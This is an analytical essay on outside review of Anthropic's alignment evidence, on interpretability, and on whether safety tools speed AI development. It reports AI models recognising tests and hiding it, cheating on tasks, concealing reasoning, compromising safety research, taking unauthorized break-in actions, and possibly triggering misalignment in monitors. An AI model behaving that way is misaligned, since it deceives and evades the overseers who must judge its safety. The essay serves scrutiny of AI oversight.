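In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would struggle to spread its objectives to other copies because monitors read the channels between them. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that a message able to trigger misalignment in one copy might also trigger it in the monitor. It recommended using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying the models' judgements.

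A model from another company can check transcripts easily enough, but checking activations is harder. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, is built from the model under study, so another company's model would first have to learn to read unfamiliar activations. Human reviewers can check the descriptions against the text the model was processing, but not directly against the activations.

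The developer holds the weights, usually builds the tools and decides which results to publish. An outsider who disagrees with an interpretation of Claude's activations cannot have another laboratory check them independently.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the latest figures on evaluation awareness, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's white-box procedure, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated behavioural audit, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's belief that it is being tested to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

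As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic could investigate by suppressing the awareness and running the same scenarios again, as it did with earlier models. Outsiders with ordinary access can vary how realistic the prompts are, but they can't run that experiment because they can't steer the activations.

### What METR concluded from the risk reports

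In its 2025 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would miss. Recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad motive, might be simple enough for a model to learn during training and do without writing anything down. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out that evaluation awareness had compromised its alignment tests. It considered such hidden reasoning unlikely in Opus 4, largely because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models improve.

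In the same review, METR gave little weight to Anthropic's auditing games, including the hidden-objective game. METR was not surprised that auditors could catch behaviours so broad, common and easy to trigger, especially when they had the training data. It wanted to know whether auditors would catch rarer or more sophisticated misalignment, and the games gave little information about that.

In its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR assessed four key claims and endorsed all but the third. It agreed with the second, that an alignment assessment including interpretability investigations had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It marked itself "Uncertain" on the third, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment, and so doubted how much the lack of evidence proved.

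METR's doubts came mostly from behavioural evidence. It expected models to recognise that the test scenarios were artificial, which made the results uninformative unless someone measured how often this happened and what it changed. METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not used identical procedures for the two models. Anthropic's assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, so METR thought there might be more. METR also found the case against three of the eight routes to catastrophe less convincing than Anthropic did, because it relied on the same assessment.

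The review hardly discusses the interpretability findings themselves. Its recommendations include studying the effects of evaluation awareness, fine-tuning models to see how well they can obscure misaligned reasoning, and reserving some alignment tests that nobody may use while improving a model.

METR (2026) still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It added that its confidence came partly from Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is sensible to use, but a company doesn't have it yet when deciding whether to release a model.

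METR has not always accepted Anthropic's conclusions. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI-automated research was very low.

Government evaluators' tests have the same limit on sensitivity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) acknowledges that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when they are confident of success, and that its current methods might not catch this.

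### What reviewers could see and publish

METR's access has varied a great deal from one review to the next.

| Review | Material METR received | Anthropic's control over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, pilot report | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample audit data, written answers and interviews | Review before publication; no changes made |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Power to veto and redact; METR reworded one minor issue |
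| September 2026, Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and 10 business days of access with visible reasoning | Power to edit the summary |
| October 2026, misalignment section of the August report | The internal version of the report | Power to veto and redact; no redactions made |
| November 2026, AI research at Anthropic | A private version of the August report and extensive other data | Power to redact; most of the key evidence removed |

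Outside reviewers of Anthropic's internal evidence have mostly reviewed what Anthropic wrote about it. METR's lists for the first four reviews don't mention weights or activations. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used its access to test research abilities, under an unpaid agreement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight.

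Reviewers can still find important errors this way. In 2025, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In 2026, METR reviewed a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher. It noticed that five of them had initially thought this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Assembling material for a reviewer can also help, as it did with Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident.

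Redactions have mattered more in some reviews than in others. Anthropic removed five passages from the public report on Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR saw all five and said they did not greatly influence its conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), needed to describe only the redactions important to its conclusions.

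Internal evidence about alignment could easily meet the same obstacle, since a detailed account of a model's circuits would also reveal something about how to build the model. The terms announced in October 2026 allow Anthropic to redact information about model architecture, among other categories.

Those terms are otherwise much more generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto and may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified.

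The critic SE Gyges doubts that any such arrangement is enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before these terms appeared, argues that METR has too few staff and is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be. METR's record of published disagreement is evidence that it does not simply approve what it receives. The October terms remove the veto but do not change the social ties.

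Funding creates another conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and its independence.

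Readers without special access depend on system cards. Simula compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier ones, and attributes the difficulty of reproducing results to internal test frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets and settings unavailable in the public interface. Outsiders could not query the models at all when Simula published its summary, because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide after a US export-control directive. Simula also criticises a safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. An outsider testing the public version might therefore be measuring a weaker model than the one described in the card.

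British government testers found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's sharpest criticism is that the card reported this result under a reassuring headline. Developers have more room for this kind of framing when they report findings from model internals, because readers can't run the tools themselves and have to rely on the developer's wording.

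### What law and company policy require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign agree to have their most capable models evaluated by independent external evaluators as well as internally, unless a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to give independent evaluators adequate free access to these models after release, including to the chain of thought and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code does not make access to activations a fixed requirement. The Act itself goes further for regulators by letting the European Commission request access to a model through its interface or other technical means, including source code.

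California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. As enacted, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far third parties were involved. The law does not require them to involve third parties, and it gives outsiders no right to inspect weights or activations. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions.

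The California law also requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition depends on what a model does, so a suspicious activation alone would probably not trigger a report. Redwood expects decision-makers to treat such evidence in much the same way.

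Anthropic's rules require outside review only in some cases. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent third party must review a risk report if the model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. In April 2026, Anthropic also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. These provisions cover review of the report, which is much easier to share than a model. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has a section on reviewers' access. METR later received employee-like access through a commitment Amodei made in a September essay.

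## Whether better tools would speed up the building of stronger models

The laws and policies on outside review leave developers mostly free to decide what to do when a model's internals look good. Developers might keep to their plans and benefit from the extra safety, or they might do more with the model or build a stronger one until the new risk exceeds the risk the tools removed.

Better tools could speed up the building of stronger models in three ways. Assurance that a model is aligned removes a reason to wait, so developers train, release or delegate sooner. Understanding how a model works can help people build a more capable one. Safety work that looks good can also weaken outside pressure for restraint.

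### Assurance and exposure

Suppose there is a 4% chance that a model is seriously misaligned without anyone having noticed. The model passes a check with new interpretability tools, and the developer lowers its estimate to 1%. The developer then allows six times as much use of the model in settings where a misaligned model could do harm. If harm is proportional to that use, expected harm rises by half, from 4% × 1 = 0.04 units to 1% × 6 = 0.06, even though the tools worked as well as the developer thought.

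If the true chance of misalignment after the pass is 3%, expected harm is 3% × 6 = 0.18 units, or 4.5 times the original. Whether the chance is 1% or 3% depends on the tools' sensitivity, the share of misaligned models they catch. Assuming they never flag a sound model, a pass lowers the chance to 1% if sensitivity is about 76%, and to 3% if it is about 26%. Nobody has measured sensitivity to realistic flaws well enough to rule out an error that large.

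In general, let r₀ and r₁ be the true risk per use before and after the tools arrive, and E₀ and E₁ the exposure. Total risk falls only if

r₀ / r₁ > E₁ / E₀

so the true risk per use has to fall by a larger factor than exposure grows. In the example, the developer could safely increase exposure up to four times if the tools work as believed, but only by a third if the true chance is 3%. The developer chooses E₁ according to what it believes about r₁, while the harm depends on what r₁ really is.

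Accepting more expected harm can be reasonable, because six times the use may also bring six times the benefit. But the developer collects much of the benefit, and other people would bear much of the harm.

The response can also be all or nothing. A developer that refuses to release any model with more than a 2% chance of misalignment would hold this one back at 4% and release it at 1%. Public exposure to the model then goes from zero to full deployment, and no reduction in risk per use can offset that increase.

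Treating harm as proportional to exposure is a simplification, because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once and requires a misaligned model. If h is the chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe per unit of exposure, the overall risk over E units is r[1 − (1 − h)^E], where r is now the chance that the model is misaligned. This risk can never exceed r, however much people use the model. The table applies the formula to the same example.

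| Chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe at the original exposure | Overall risk before the tools | Risk at six times the exposure, if 1% is right | Risk at six times the exposure, if the truth is 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.18% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.47% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

In the bottom row, even the weaker tools reduce the risk, because a misaligned model would almost certainly have caused a catastrophe without the extra exposure. Extra exposure matters most when misaligned models would usually do little damage at present levels of use. The table covers only increased use of the same model. If the developer builds a stronger one, h and the size of the loss can rise too.

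Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, and they have argued for decades about whether it happens with cars. Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that American drivers had reacted to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, which cancelled out nearly all of its benefit. Later research has mostly not supported so large an effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for instance, found in 2003 that seat belts reduced traffic deaths, with no significant sign of compensation. So people don't always take enough extra risk to cancel out a safety improvement. Cars are only a loose guide to AI, though, because drivers who speed endanger themselves and, unlike AI companies, don't have investors who want them to go faster.

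Anthropic has described something similar in its own models. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared this to mountaineering, where climbers hire experienced guides in order to go to more dangerous places, so gains in caution and capability tend to cancel out. This is evidence that capability can grow faster than alignment from one model to the next, but not that better safety tools led Anthropic to build the stronger model.

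Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, comes closer to making that link in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If the decision to continue depends on that belief, anything that strengthens the belief, including a misleading scan, also strengthens the case for continuing.

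### Understanding a model well enough to improve it

Anthropic's early interpretability research described induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying whatever followed it. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), which introduced an architecture called H3, drew on this work to create two small tests of the ability. In one, a model has to remember the token that follows a special marker. In the other, it has to learn which token goes with which key, so that after "a 2 c 4 b 3" the key "c" should produce "4". The paper compared two-layer models trained on 5,000 examples, with various modules in place of attention.

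They wanted to replace attention because it compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. H3 instead uses a state space model, which carries a running summary of the text. The computation this needs grows only slightly faster than the length, so H3 can handle longer texts.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It adds that the designers of a successor, Hyena, also credited research on the mechanisms of transformers, the standard architecture. According to the post, neither design is likely to become the state of the art or bring advanced AI much closer. One commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that none of these had reached the best models, since few clever structural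 ideas still help at larger scales. H3 therefore shows that interpretability research can contribute to capability advances, but suggests that it had contributed little as of 2023.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) gives another example. Engineers had used a method very similar to the logit lens to make models run faster, but they had not cited the logit lens, so they may not have needed interpretability research to think of it.

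Another 2023 post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describes several ways such research could help developers. Making a network easier to understand might directly make it more capable, although the post reports no known case of this. A finding might inspire another design, as happened with the H3 architecture. Or a tool might speed up ordinary engineering by showing whether a model has learned a particular concept, so engineers need fewer rounds of fine-tuning. This last possibility matters most for certification, because a tool that reliably finds flaws also shows engineers what to fix.

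The post also warns that the small capability gains so far aren't reassuring. Interpretability will probably become useful for safety and for capabilities at about the same time, so small gains may only mean that it doesn't work very well yet. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers quoted in the post, thinks that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, in ordinary code. He expects that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, since people found today's architectures largely by guesswork. A commenter on the post compared interpretability to quantum mechanics, which can't be divided into separate branches for reactors and bombs.

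Others thought this worry was exaggerated. Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse. Neel Nanda agreed that real success would help both safety and capabilities, but considered interpretability far better on balance than most capabilities work. He also opposed secrecy. One commenter quoted the view that having capabilities arrive six months early would be worth it if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

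The answer depends largely on how much one more idea would help capabilities work and alignment work. In the discussion of H3, one commenter argued that capabilities work gains more from any given insight because it is easier and employs more people. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because if developers already have many ways to make models stronger, one more may add little, while a single workable method could greatly help alignment researchers who have none. The reply is logically correct, but it applies only if the insight gives alignment researchers a workable method.

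The publishing post recommends sharing risky findings with a small group of trusted people first. It also warns that a few findings will probably account for most of the effect, so publishing five minor results without harm is weak evidence that publishing a major one would be safe.

Some recent results could help developers build better models, though these gains have not been measured. The pruning experiment on Qwen suggests that a model can do without most of its neuron activations with little loss in performance. If engineers could predict which activations to skip before computing them, they might run models more cheaply. Goodfire's intentional design would give developers more control over what a model learns from its data, which they could use to add skills as well as to prevent faults. OpenAI's weight-sparse models support Casper's point, because making them readable also made them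 extremely expensive to train.

### Segerie's wider critique

Segerie argues that interpretability may do more harm than good overall, and criticises the plan to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. Segerie says that a feature is not dangerous in itself, since one that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. A system can also deceive people through the way its parts interact with each other and with the world, even if no single part is dangerous.

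Segerie also thinks other methods would usually work better, such as adversarial prompts, model organisms and reading what a model writes before it acts. The first AI able to plan a catastrophe would probably have to do much of its planning in writing, which overseers could read more easily than activations.

Segerie's essay comes closest to the question of speed in its section on harms. Segerie warns that people easily mistake a little understanding for a guarantee, and that some safety research makes capabilities research look legitimate, which Segerie calls safety washing. Engineers will also find it easier to use an insight for capabilities than for safety, because only capabilities have clear measures. Segerie's main objection is that interpretability reinforces the idea that people must build powerful, dangerous AI and then align it. Segerie would prefer not to build it until society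 is better prepared.

A commenter strongly disagreed with judging new science by its foreseeable uses, arguing that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding it. The commenter also rejected the argument that researchers should avoid useful work because it might encourage others to do something bad, and said that making AI safe by design requires understanding what happens inside it. Segerie answered that the first point could justify any line of research, and that the benefits still have to outweigh the harms. The commenter did agree that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability.

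Evidence since then has not clearly settled the disagreement. Anthropic learned of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents from transcripts, as Segerie might have predicted. But written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what models are doing, which weakens Segerie's preferred alternative. Tools that examine model internals have also revealed concealment that was missing from the written reasoning, though they are still far from providing the understanding the commenter hoped for.

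Alek Westover (2026) raises a similar worry about safety cases in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under the policy Westover criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and halt development if they are not convinced. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would then carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". Readings of a model's internals could make this worse, because outsiders can rarely check them.

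There is less direct evidence that reassuring safety work has weakened outside pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one relevant case. Anthropic sent Congress a reassuring letter saying that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then walked the letter back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. However, Anthropic's similar account in July had relied on what the models wrote, not on their activations.

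Safety work can also speed up development by helping a company hire. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that leading the field also accelerates it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that a race to the top encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even the best of those practices inadequate. Interpretability attracts newcomers especially strongly. Segerie reports that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other events.

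### How better tools could slow development

The case against better tools depends on the assumption that worry about misalignment slows developers down. If competition determines their speed instead, they will build stronger models at the same rate with or without the tools. Tools that cut the chance of misalignment from 4% to 1% would then remove three quarters of the expected harm.

The baseline should therefore be the exposure there would have been without the tools, not today's exposure. Suppose exposure would have tripled anyway, and the tools lead the developer to increase it sixfold. Expected harm would have been 4% × 3 = 0.12 units without the tools and is 1% × 6 = 0.06 units with them, so the tools have halved it. If the true chance is 3% rather than 1%, expected harm with the tools is 0.18 units, so they have still raised it by half. The danger is greatest with cautious developers,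 since a clean result would change their plans most.

Better tools could also slow development by revealing problems in models. Nanda's 2022 list of ways interpretability might help, which Segerie set out to rebut, included finding real examples of models that seem aligned but are deceptive, which could make it much easier to agree on slowing down. Segerie accepted this as a good way to bring about change, but said that researchers could demonstrate deception by other means. Segerie also quoted Rohin Shah's objection that if a careful developer finds a fatal flaw and holds its model back, somebody less careful may release a similar one. Finding such a flaw therefore reduces the overall risk much more if the evidence also persuades the developer's competitors.

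A delay also helps more if researchers have useful work to do during it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that Amodei lists interpretability among the four areas that would benefit, along with operations, alignment, and testing. Rapid improvement in the tools strengthens the case for waiting, but that case weakens if the tools already seem good enough.

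Internal tests could also help people enforce a pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Companies could agree on an internal test that a model must pass before development resumes, and they might trust each other more if they could examine each other's models. However, no one can tell from one model's activations whether its developer is secretly training another. Finding that out requires information about computing power and access to the company.

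Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: developing AI safely, evaluating risk, and restraining development when safety requires it. Interpretability can improve the first two. Risk compensation is a failure of the third, and better interpretability tools don't fix it.

Better tools could also replace worse reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic argued partly from experience that Mythos Preview probably wouldn't consistently defy instructions, since earlier models had been in use for some time without doing so. Transformer reports that Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the new model was so much more capable. A company that is going to release a model anyway would do better to rely on a test of the model's internals whose sensitivity is known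 than on this kind of argument. In the same assessment, interpretability tools indicated unspoken suspicion of a test in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural testing. That finding reduced the assurance developers could take from the model's good behaviour, which they might otherwise have acted on.

### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's decisions during the year offer a limited test, since the company has both strong interpretability tools and a commercial reason to move quickly.

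| Month | Decision | Main reason given | Role of interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Limit Mythos Preview to selected partners | Its cybersecurity skills | Exposed concealment in early versions, but this was not the reason for the limit |
| August | Raise the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" | Uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents | The incidents came to light through transcripts |
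| September | Release Claude Fable 5.1 | Assessment that alignment risk was low | Supporting analysis that found no significant misalignment |
| November | Delay the next pretraining run | A higher standard for security and alignment | The passage announcing the delay names no internal finding |

If assurance controlled the pace of development, the worse rating should have slowed Anthropic down, and around the start of September the company did slow down to some extent. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. The reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old work. Yet Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the same time. The white-box analysis of that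 model was reassuring but was only supporting evidence in the assessment. Interpretability may have made the release a little easier, but nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it was the deciding factor.

In his September essay, Amodei's reasons for slowing down were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. People could recognise both without looking inside a model.

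OpenAI had also slowed down after a summer of visible problems. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold while the company studied what chief executive Sam Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. If he is right, worried employees can affect a company's pace, and an impressive but unreliable scan could do harm by reassuring them too early.

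Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It affects pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a passage from his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, so it postponed the run by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. He adds that no incident prompted the decision. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". Anthropic may therefore work on interpretability during the delay, even if that wasn't the reason for it.

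The announcement alone can't show whether the delay was safety washing. One reader of that post asked how anyone could know, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training. Another thought somebody inside the company would speak up if the delay were a cover for racing ahead.

The delay also has little effect on capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues in the meantime, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland calculates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. If better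 tools had led Anthropic to skip the November delay, dangerous capabilities would have arrived only a few days sooner, so better tools would have a larger effect if they led Anthropic to drop the 14-day rule.

Both sides can cite the November decision. Anthropic waited because it lacked enough assurance, so a convincing internal test could have let it start sooner. But better tools would also help it judge honestly whether it had met its own standard. Outsiders could tell these effects apart if Anthropic stated in advance which results would prolong the delay and how much more use of the model a clean result would allow.
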